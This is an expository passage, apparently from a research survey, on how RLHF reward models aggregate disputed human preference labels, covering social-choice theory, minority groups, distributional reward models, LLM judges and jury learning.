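Training on comparisons of F and P also produces the same scores whether F wins 60% of them because raters hold firm opposing views or because they are all undecided. Choosing F would give 40% of a firmly divided population a response they consistently reject, but nobody in an undecided population would have a lasting objection.

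Retesting raters separates these cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that the lasting part of the disagreement equals the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier label. The table applies this formula to three populations that all choose F 60% of the time.

| Population | Different raters disagree | Same rater changes answer | Lasting disagreement |
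|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose F, 40% always choose P | 48% | 0% | 48 points |
| Half choose F 80% of the time, half 40% | 48% | 40% | 8 points |
| Everyone chooses F 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 points |

A developer could collect the repeats on a small calibration sample and keep ordinary labels for the rest. But repeats don't reveal how many raters had no preference. If 20% of raters prefer F and the other 80% see no difference and guess, F wins 60% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows that letting raters abstain identifies this group.

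Carelessness adds another ambiguity. Xing proves that if attention and default habits can vary from pair to pair, any set of true preferences can fit any set of comparison frequencies. For example, raters might prefer P by 2 points when they think carefully, but give the question only half their attention. If they also have a strong enough habit of choosing the first option, and F always comes first, they will choose F 60% of the time. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. Developers can at least remove the effect of position by shuffling the responses.

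Different mixes of raters can also produce the same pairwise labels. Suppose half of one population ranks the responses F, P, R and the other half ranks them R, P, F. In a second population, half rank them P, F, R and half rank them R, F, P. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, although everyone's second choice is P in the first and F in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers need rankings of three or more responses to recover the mix of rater types. The InstructGPT raters produced such rankings, but training on separate pairs discards the extra information.

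The score gap distinguishes unanimous agreement from an even split if the developer keeps every label, so Gârbacea's claim that a pooled reward model can't tell them apart is too strong. But equal scores don't always mean an even split. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses F, P, R from best to worst, a third P, R, F, and a third R, F, P. Then F beats P, P beats R and R beats F, each by two to one. All three responses have a Borda count of 0.5, so the reward model scores them equally and wrongly predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that cycles like this have led researchers to propose methods that don't depend on a single score.

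### Minority groups

A group that makes up a small share of the raters has little influence on a pooled reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put a lower limit on the resulting error. They assume that a reward model describes each response by a list of features and adds them up with different weights. The weights learned from everybody's labels differ from those that fit one group alone by at least

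ε(1 − η) / 4*D*

where η is the group's share of the data, *D* is a limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from other people's. The limit rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. The comparison between F and P shows why. If 80% of raters choose F and 20% choose P, the pooled rate for F is 0.8. This is 0.2 away from the permissive group's own rate of 1, but 0.8 away from the cautious group's rate of 0.

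A second theorem extends the result to the language model. A model trained on the pooled reward does worse by a group's own standard than one trained for that group alone, and the guaranteed loss again grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. However, when groups want different responses, any model that gives everyone the same response will fall short for at least one group. This loss comes from sharing one model, so a better reward model couldn't remove it.

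Overall accuracy can hide a reward model's poor accuracy on a smaller group of raters. Chakraborty and colleagues trained reward models on labels from two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers from each group, the model predicted the first group's choices with 70% accuracy and the second's with 67%. When the second group outnumbered the first by ten to one, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, which is worse than guessing, and rose to 72% for the second. On a test set with the same ten-to-one mix, overall accuracy would have been about 69%, almost the same as with equal groups.

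They propose fitting a separate reward model to each group and then training the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* identifies a difficulty with rules of this kind. Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of a group's utilities changes none of its choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. The paper proves that only a form of weighted sum gives the same best model whichever constants a developer uses.

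In the self-harm example, changing one group's constant changes which answer the rule picks. With the utilities in the table, the partial answer is best for the worst-off group, which gets at least 0.8 from it. If we subtract 20 from all the permissive group's utilities, that group becomes the worst off whatever the chatbot does, and the rule picks the full answer. Yet the subtraction wouldn't change any rater's choice in any comparison. Somebody therefore has to decide when two groups are equally badly off before a developer can use the rule to protect the worst-off group.

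### Strategic rating

Under a Borda count, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. When 60% of raters are permissive, the partial answer beats the full one, 0.63 to 0.57. If all the permissive raters claim to prefer the refusal to the partial answer, the partial answer falls to 0.43, the refusal rises to 0.50 and the full answer wins with 0.57. Slightly more than a third of them would be enough to change the winner.

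The lie works only if the language model gives the highest-scoring response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between pairs of options with the probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. It proves that the model affects each person's welfare exactly as if it picked a rater at random for each question and followed that rater's choice. Under that procedure, claiming to prefer R to P would change the outcome only when the choice is between those two, and the permissive rater would then get more refusals in place of partial answers. Nobody can gain by lying if raters always choose consistently.

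This result assumes that the questions in training match those in use and that the language model keeps the raters' proportions. Strong optimisation changes those proportions, which makes strategic rating more worthwhile.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misrepresenting their preferences. It also considers methods that leave only a small incentive to do so. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the proposed method as taking the median of several fitted models, which limits how far one person's labels can pull the result. These results don't show that raters lie. A contractor paid to compare responses may not know how the developer will combine the labels or care which response wins, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might know and care.

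### How much average utility is lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the harm from pooling as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of the best achievable average utility.

Their raters are inconsistent in an informative way. Each follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a sharpness *s*. When *s* is 5, someone with the largest possible preference picks the better response 99% of the time, and someone who barely cares picks almost at random. Inconsistency therefore shows how much people care, which comparisons couldn't reveal when every rater had a firm choice. If each person gives one label and there are many possible responses, the distortion of any method is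 at least

(*s*/2) × (1 + e^(−*s*)) / (1 − e^(−*s*))

or about 2.5 when *s* is 5. The Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this, about 6.4.

Some of the loss is unavoidable because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. Suppose 9% of raters value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 91% value that response at 0 and the others at 0.04. When *s* is 5, the few strong preferences almost balance the many weak ones, and every comparison splits about 50/50. The response the 9% prefer has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the labels.

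Pooling can do much more damage when a penalty keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, most comparisons involve a response that the language model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the rare comparison between the two responses that the language model usually gives. The distortion can then grow exponentially with *s*, and it has no upper limit if the developer doesn't choose the two responses in each pair independently.

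Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in a majority of comparisons, achieves the lowest possible distortion in all these settings. This guarantee covers the worst case, and another method can still do better in some cases. If 60% of raters are permissive and choose with complete consistency, Nash learning would always pick the full answer, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. The Borda count picks the partial answer, which has a far higher average utility.

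The worst cases may also be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a randomly chosen rater can lose almost all the achievable utility when a small group cares intensely and a large majority is mildly opposed. They didn't find this extreme pattern in four datasets of people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, and the loss was limited. But none of the datasets came from a study of chatbot safety, where a few people might face a severe harm that most raters would never experience.

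### Assumptions that real training breaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. In a simulation with a simple set of options, the learned scores closely matched the Borda count. Training on real conversations departs from all three assumptions.

HH-RLHF has about 160,000 pairs of responses, spread over many conversations. A typical response is compared with only one other and gets one label, so nobody observes its Borda count. The reward model has to infer its score from responses to other prompts, and may rely on superficial similarities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that, unlike an election with a fixed list of candidates, a language model can write endless variations, and the model itself changes while the developer is still collecting data.

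When developers don't sample responses uniformly, a modified form of the theorem still holds if they draw both responses in a pair independently from the same source. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* defines the Borda count for this case as the chance of beating a response drawn from that source, so the source affects the ranking. With 60% permissive raters and equal numbers of full and partial answers, P comes first only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the responses. Generating the responses with a model that refuses less could therefore reverse the ranking of F and P, even if no rater changed their opinion.

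If every rater prefers A to B, A wins at least as often as B against any third response, so the Borda count and an unrestricted reward model both score A higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model can score B higher when its scores must be weighted sums of a few features. In their example, every rater prefers one of two responses with nearly identical features, but the weights that best fit all the other comparisons put the two in the wrong order. Modern reward models are far more flexible, but they also have to score new responses by features learned from old ones.

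### The case against counting strong preferences more

Average utility accounts for how strongly the cautious raters in the self-harm example object, which the Borda count ignores. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. If 99% of raters value a factual answer about self-harm at 1, and 1% value it at −1,000, its average utility is about −9. A refusal worth 0 would win, so 1% of raters could block factual answers about self-harm for everyone.

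Averaging would also reward raters for exaggerating. A cautious rater who wrote −1,000 instead of −10 would have a hundred times the effect. Under a Borda count, that rater can't push the full answer below last place. Ignoring the strength of judgements hides a severe harm, but it also protects the result from people who overstate one. Wojtowicz and colleagues build their strategyproof voting rules on this principle, counting only which side each person takes and not how strongly.

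One proposed compromise maximises average welfare while keeping every person's welfare above a chosen floor. Welfare here is measured relative to picking between responses at random, so adding a constant to somebody's utilities makes no difference. In a test on 2,387 people's choices between language-model responses, ordinary pooled training left some people worse off than random choice would have. A floor can prevent this but reduces average welfare, and most of the reduction in the test came from protecting a small number of people.

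Those calculations are used to estimate the strength of each person's preferences from how consistently they chose, so a person facing grave harm could look the same as one with a firm taste in formatting. The developer also has to choose the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that who should choose it is a governance question, which they don't address.

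## Experiments with reward models trained on disputed labels

The mathematical results assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models learn from thousands of labelled pairs, most of them with different prompts, and have to score a new response from its wording. Experiments can therefore test whether a reward model learns to recognise responses people disagree about, which the theorems leave open.

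Researchers long had little suitable data for training reward models on disputed labels, because public datasets had either one label per pair of responses or a combined verdict that hid any disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and trained reward models on them.

### What divided the raters

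In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between a rater's scores for the two responses in a pair as that rater's preference. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the roughly 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement.

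One dissenter is enough to make a pair count as diverging, so a diverging pair need not divide people evenly. If one person in ten would choose the less popular response, a panel of four will split on 34% of such pairs and a panel of three on 27%. Panel size may therefore explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

The researchers read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and listed the reasons raters disagreed. Three of the researchers then independently sorted 50 more from each dataset by cause. Their agreement had a kappa of just under 0.6, so identifying the cause of a disagreement is partly a matter of judgement. The columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes.

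| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

This is the analysis behind the estimate, mentioned earlier, that errors explain fewer than a quarter of disagreements.

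In some of the disputed refusals, one response complied and the other refused. One user asked what concepts would suit a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response declined, and the other called the question fascinating and began to answer it. Another user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response listed some, and the other said there were none. In other cases, both responses rejected the request, and raters disagreed about how to reject it. When a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one response said that Latinos can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologised and said that they are not privileged. A developer who has decided that a model should refuse such requests therefore still has to decide how it should refuse.

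Safety refusals appear in the MultiPref sample but not in the HelpSteer2 one, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, whereas HelpSteer2 annotators judged only helpfulness. Experiments on HelpSteer2 therefore mostly concern disagreements about taste and clarity. Even in MultiPref, only about one in six disagreements involves a safety refusal.

### Confident scores on disputed pairs

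Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every individual label, then tested the models on at least 500 new pairs. If a model had learned which pairs divide people, it would give the two responses in those pairs closer scores than in other pairs.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two responses' scores into the predicted share of raters who would prefer the higher-scored one. For the MultiPref model trained on majority labels, this prediction averaged 79% for pairs on which the real raters had agreed and 80% for pairs on which they had diverged. Training on every label lowered these averages to 67% and 66%, so the model predicted more disagreement overall, but not specifically on the pairs where raters had diverged. On HelpSteer2, the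 model trained on every label was slightly less confident about diverging pairs (68%) than agreed ones (72%).

Keeping every label limits the gap between the two scores on a disputed pair that the model trains on many times. To limit the gap on a new pair, the model has to infer from the text that people would disagree, and these models couldn't do that.

The researchers measured this with ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly drawn diverging pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly drawn agreed pair. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, regardless of the training labels. Two larger reward models from other developers did no better on MultiPref, where Skywork scored 0.49 and Nemotron 0.40.

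Small differences between these figures mean little, because the MultiPref test set had only 74 pairs on which raters significantly preferred opposite responses and 127 on which they agreed. With samples this small, chance alone would typically move the result by about 0.04. A perfect score wasn't attainable, because four raters are too few to tell for certain whether a pair is disputed. If 85% of people prefer one response, all four raters will choose it about half the time (0.85⁴ = 0.52), so two equally contentious pairs can easily end up in different categories.

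Results at or below 0.5 are still surprising, since one would expect disputed responses to be closer in quality. Such results may occur because disputed responses often differ in an obvious way, such as length or whether they refuse. A reward model that has learned which of these features the average rater likes will give the two responses very different scores. The experiments didn't test this explanation, but length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets.

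### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. In the version that Zhang and colleagues recommend, the model gives a response two numbers, an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve of the scores that different raters would give it. The difference between the scores of A and B is then also a bell curve, with

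average = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

A rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other as well, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. During training, the researchers estimate ρ from the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

The next step is to divide the curve into ranges, one for each label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who would give that label. Suppose A has an average of 1, B has an average of 0, and ρ is zero. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that almost no raters will prefer B. If both are 1, it predicts that 14% will. Training adjusts the averages and standard deviations to bring the predicted shares close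 to the recorded ones.

To flag a disputed pair, the researchers take the gap between the two responses' average scores and subtract a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result means that the averages are close, that people's scores vary widely, or both. The table compares this method with others. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the response that a rater preferred.

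| Method | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref ROC-AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
| One score, every label | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Average and spread, earlier training method | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Average and spread, new training method | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Predicted share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 66% | 0.65 |

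The new method detects disagreement better than a single score does, with no loss of accuracy, but it is still a weak detector, with an ROC-AUC of 0.62. If a developer had equal numbers of diverging and agreed pairs and discarded the half that looked most disputed, this would remove about 58% of the diverging pairs and 42% of the agreed ones, assuming the detector's scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width.

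It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from predicting a spread. The new method learns from ties and from whether a preference is slight or significant, while the earlier method, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, learns only from which response won. The researchers didn't train a Bradley-Terry model on preference strength, so the richer labels might account for some of the improvement.

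The last method in the table needs each rater's score for each response. It flags a response as divisive if the model predicts both 1s and 5s. Zhang and colleagues applied it to WildBench, a set of real user requests for testing chatbots, and read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted divisiveness. In 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused. This suggests the detector works on refusals even though it was trained on data with almost no safety disputes. But the researchers don't report how common such splits were among the other prompts, so we can't tell how much better it did than random selection.

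### Scoring a response by its low end

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models in 2023, before these individual labels were available. They wanted to detect hidden context that nobody had recorded, and tested the models on the conflicting instructions in HH-RLHF.

At first the conflict had little effect, because a reward model could use the prompt to determine which standard to apply. Most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary requests, and most in the harmlessness half were provocations. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. The prompt then no longer revealed the instruction, but the experiment exaggerates a problem that was milder in the original dataset. Given the original rater's instruction, GPT-3.5 chose the same label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed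 with their raters.

The test used 187 pairs of chatbot responses to adversarial prompts, which people had written to get harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The researchers also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

| Training labels and scoring | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52% | 73% |
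| Harmlessness labels only | 4% | 50% |
| Mixed labels, one score | 25% | 68% |
| Mixed labels, average and spread, scored by average | 30% | 68% |
| Mixed labels, average and spread, scored by low end | 20% | 66% |
| Mixed labels, ten score levels, scored by average | 32% | 66% |
| Mixed labels, ten score levels, scored by low end | 13% | 66% |

The model trained only on harmlessness labels was the safest, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the 25% result for mixed labels to pooled training, which averages an answer's wins across both instructions, as their Borda count theorem predicts. A harmful answer often wins enough helpfulness comparisons to outweigh its losses on harmlessness.

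The safer results come from risk-averse scoring, which ranks each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. If the scores are normally distributed, that is 2.33 standard deviations below the average. For example, a harmful answer with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 gets −1.33, while a refusal with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets −0.20. The refusal ranks higher despite its lower average because its labels are more consistent.

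Predicting a spread of scores doesn't improve safety unless the developer uses the spread to score responses. Both distributional models preferred the harmful response slightly more often than the ordinary model did when responses were scored by their averages. With low-end scoring, the version with ten score levels preferred the harmful response about half as often as the ordinary model, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed the same. The bell-curve version's rate was 20%, which isn't clearly different from the ordinary model's 25% in a test of this size.

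The spread also indicated a problem with the dataset as a whole. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in predicted utility came from differences between responses, rather than from the spread within each response's scores. For the bell-curve model, this share was 89% with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with the mixture. A developer could notice a drop like this without knowing that raters had followed two different instructions.

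However, the labels in this experiment conflicted because raters had different instructions, not because they disputed what is harmful. The two instructions were equally common, so the model saw many labels against each kind of harmful answer. In a real dispute over a borderline request, the objectors might be 5% of raters, and the model would have to learn the spread from far fewer opposing labels. When Zhang and colleagues trained models the same way on real disagreements, the models identified those disagreements only slightly better than chance. They were also much less accurate than the model in the 2023 experiment, perhaps because the datasets were much smaller.

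Low-end scoring also can't recover how bad an outcome would be, because the comparisons don't record it. In the example question about self-harm in the academic literature, the full answer loses 20% of its comparisons with the partial answer. Low-end scoring would probably favour the partial answer whether the cautious raters feared a death or merely disliked the tone.

A rule based on the bottom 1% gives a few objectors a great deal of influence, which could cause over-refusal. The helpfulness test wouldn't reveal this, because most of its prompts were harmless requests that few people would object to. A better test would use requests that look alarming but deserve an answer. The developer also has to choose the percentile, and using the bottom 20% instead of the bottom 1% means more people must object before their view prevails.

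### Language models in place of raters

Collecting several human labels for every pair is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to estimate how much people would disagree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They turned the ten votes into a margin *m*, which is 1 if the votes are unanimous, 0.6 if they split 8 to 2, and 0 if they split evenly. The reward model's penalty for each pair then becomes

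−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−(score gap − *m*))))

where the score gap is the human rater's chosen response minus the rejected one. The margin makes training demand a wider gap on pairs that seem clear. At a gap of 0.41, for example, the pressure to widen it is about 60% stronger when *m* is 1 than when *m* is 0. Padmakumar and colleagues call this reward regularisation. But when *m* is 0 the penalty is the ordinary one, so if a disputed pair has only one human label, that label still pushes the gap wider. The method stretches the gaps on clear pairs without holding down the gaps on disputed ones.

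To test the margin, three people looked at 150 pairs of responses and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several good answers, adding the margin raised the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. With so few pairs, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.06, as much as the improvement, though testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. On the 25 pairs from HH-RLHF, the correlation was 0.97 with or without the margin, so the experiment gives no evidence that regularisation helps with disputes about harm.

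Ten answers from one language model vary because the model picks its words with some randomness, so the variation resembles one rater's instability more than disagreement between ten people. If the model always condemns a certain request, its answers will agree even if the public is divided. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for using language models to represent varied preferences is mixed, and that the method could misrepresent some groups.

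Model judges, which compare responses in place of human raters, also tend to pick a winner even when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge a standard prompt for comparing chatbots and counted how often it picked a winner. On MultiPref, it did so for 73% of the pairs on which people had agreed and 74% of the pairs on which they had disagreed. When most raters had called a pair a tie, it still picked a winner 43% of the time.

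The judge tended to favour compliance over refusal in disputed comparisons. The researchers examined diverging MultiPref pairs with prompts from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, where one response complied and the other refused. The complying response won 68% of the time, the refusal won 18%, and the rest were ties. When both responses were refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly said the model could not comply won 22%.

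The 68% result means that a developer whose policy is to refuse whenever a substantial minority objects would lose most of these comparisons. It doesn't prove that the judge was more permissive than people, since the researchers don't report how human votes divided on the same pairs, and raters might have leaned towards compliance too. On the WildBench prompts that the researchers had identified as disputes over compliance, the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. Developers who used such a judge to label training data would be favouring compliance in these disputes without having decided to.

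Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call disputed pairs ties, and they recommend removing these pairs from general tests of ability. That is sensible for tests of writing or coding, but in a safety test the disputed requests are often the ones a developer most needs to examine, and a tie gives no guidance on how the chatbot should respond. A judge that applies a written policy could reasonably pick a winner even when the public is divided.

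The judge's bias could also affect how models handle missing context. A chatbot that receives the self-harm question might sensibly ask why the user wants to know. On a separate set of unclear requests, a judge scored responses an average of 8.5 out of 10 when they covered several interpretations and 6.9 when they asked the user to clarify. Those requests weren't chosen for being dangerous, but a model trained on such scores might learn to answer before asking for clarification.

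### Labels that reward models reject

A dataset with one label per pair contains no direct record of disagreement. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) instead looked at which human labels a reward model fails to reproduce. They used two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. One was trained on HH-RLHF and three datasets for other tasks, such as summarising, and the second was trained on only those three.

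On average, training on HH-RLHF led the reward model to score harmless text above harmful text. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo tag every conversation with features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, and estimated how much each feature changed the score when the others stayed the same. Harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before the training and 2.09 points higher afterwards, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the model was relying less on style.

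After training, the reward model gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected in 26% of all HH-RLHF pairs. It disagreed with the human label both before and after training in 18% of pairs, and only after training in 8%. These figures include pairs the model had trained on, whose labels a sufficiently large model could in principle have memorised.

The researchers then checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's tags supported the human label or the reward model. The tags showed no difference between the responses in 73% of the pairs, which suggests that many responses were hard to tell apart. In the remaining pairs, the tags supported the human label in 86% of cases where the reward model had always agreed with it. Where the reward model had always disagreed, they supported the label in only 34% of cases, and so usually favoured the reward model.

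Some of those labels may be mistakes, or opinions that few people share. But the two models could also misunderstand harm in the same way, since both learned language largely from human text and may have absorbed similar habits. Revel and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and say that where two responses are similar, either the human labels or the reward model's judgement could be unreliable. One label per pair isn't enough to determine which.

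The study of reward regularisation gives weak evidence that reward models can learn well from noisy labels. Its baseline, an OpenAssistant reward model trained on the same four datasets, matched people's estimates of public opinion almost perfectly on 25 HH-RLHF pairs, although Revel and colleagues' model rejected a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels. A model can average out individual raters' quirks and so represent the typical rater better than many single labels do. But 25 pairs are too few to establish this, and the typical rater's view may be the wrong guide when the dispute is about values.

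The scores of later reward models also conflict with many of these labels. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), two Skywork models that rank among the best on a general benchmark matched the human label on only 62% and 64% of HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs. Low accuracy on this dataset is therefore hard to interpret, because a better reward model might not score much higher.

That study mainly tested whether a reward model changes its verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The researchers took pairs the models had judged correctly and searched for rewordings that would reverse the verdict. They succeeded on 41% and 38% of the pairs for the two Skywork models, and on 53% for Beaver, a reward model from a project on safety training. Because they searched for wordings that worked, these are not the rates at which an ordinary paraphrase would change a verdict. In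 a test closer to ordinary paraphrasing, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the HH-RLHF pairs in a different tone. Agreement with the human labels fell only from 74% to 71%.

A reward model normally gives identical text the same score, so it would pass the retests that human raters fail. Its instability shows up when the wording changes. Disagreement among the raters need not be the cause, since a model could learn to rely on superficial features even from unanimous labels. Ambiguous pairs make the instability easier to trigger, because a small change in score is enough to reverse a narrow gap, but they also make it harder to define. The study's definition of instability requires that people prefer the same response before and after the rewording. On a pair that divides people 60/40, a slightly warmer tone might also change the majority's preference, and the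 reward model would then be right to change its ranking.

A classifier using features of the reward model's internal activity distinguished reworded HH-RLHF pairs from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy in the three models. The researchers extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. A learned correction to the scores then restored 21% to 65% of the reversed verdicts, but it also reversed 6% to 15% of the correct verdicts on unaltered pairs. Training this correction requires knowing which response should win, so the correction can't be applied to a dispute until somebody has decided the answer.

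### What happens after the reward model

None of these five studies trained a language model on the resulting reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues, Revel and colleagues, Padmakumar and colleagues and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* went no further than the reward model, and Zhang and colleagues examined only reward models and judges. The 25% in the HH-RLHF experiment is therefore the share of harmful responses that a reward model preferred in prepared pairs. It doesn't measure how often a finished chatbot would give harmful answers to adversarial prompts. Bai and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues did train language models on their rewards, but they didn't compare ways of handling disputed labels.

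The reward model's mistaken scores would do little damage if the chatbot rarely produced the harmful responses they favour during the last stage of training. But training could also lead the chatbot to responses that no rater compared, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* cites 2023 work by Shen and colleagues, which found that inconsistent rewards reduce the quality of the language model trained on them. That is a reason to expect harm, although the work concerned inconsistency in general, not disputes about safety.

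Strong optimisation could also erase the benefit of scores that better reflect disagreement, because it can make the chatbot choose the higher-scoring response almost every time, even when the gap is small. The developer has to use disagreement explicitly for it to change what the chatbot does, for instance by judging each response by the low end of its range of scores or by rewarding a clarifying question.

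A direct experiment would train several copies of one language model, each with a different reward: one based on majority labels, one on every individual label, and one on low-end scores. Raters from both sides of a dispute would then judge the copies' answers to borderline, ordinary and clearly dangerous requests. This could measure both over-refusal and harmful compliance, and show whether the people outvoted in the original labelling are any more satisfied with the finished chatbot.

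## Experiments with separate standards for individuals and groups

A distributional reward model can predict that raters will disagree about a response without predicting which raters will object. If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can model each rater or group separately and decide afterwards whose judgement should count. The developer could also use these records to make a chatbot apply a different standard of harm for each user.

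### Choosing a jury

An early version of this idea came from research on toxic comments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) cites earlier work in which a toxicity classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once dissenting raters' labels were counted. No classifier can satisfy everyone when raters disagree, so Gordon et al. wanted developers to choose openly whom to satisfy. Their system predicts how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the jurors' predicted scores determine the verdict.

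The system predicts a rater's score much as a film recommender predicts a viewer's, from that viewer's other ratings and the ratings of similar viewers. But nobody has rated the new comment, so the system relies on its wording. A language model turns the comment into a list of numbers, and the system combines these with numbers that represent the individual rater and the rater's groups, defined by traits such as gender, race and politics. To reach a verdict, it draws many juries that fit the developer's specification, averages the predicted scores in each, and takes the median of the averages.

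The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average score is above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. If six jurors would give it 1.4 and six 0.4, the average is 0.9 and the comment passes. Replacing two lenient jurors with strict ones raises the average to 1.07, and the comment fails.

In the training data, 17,280 people had rated 107,620 social-media comments, with five ratings for each comment. On new comments, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90, and a version of the system given each rater's groups but not their identity was off by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual rater, which fits the small effect of demographic traits in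 PluriHarms. The standard classifier's average error was also much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for white raters (0.87), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.60).

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary social network. Compared with the dataset's raters, the 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of this difference probably comes from the jury system itself, which makes different predictions from a standard classifier even when both represent the same people. Running the jury system with the dataset's original mix of raters would have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices. The 31.5-fold increase also means that non-binary people made up at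 most about 3% of the original raters, so the juries gave a small number of people a great deal of influence.

The majority of a jury can still outvote the minority. The method lets the developer choose who is on the jury, and Gordon and colleagues consider that choice the developer's responsibility. They predicted ratings of comments and didn't train a reward model. A developer could use a jury's predicted score as a reward, but only with a dataset that records who gave each label and has enough labels from each rater (at least 20 in their study).

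### Training for the worst-off group

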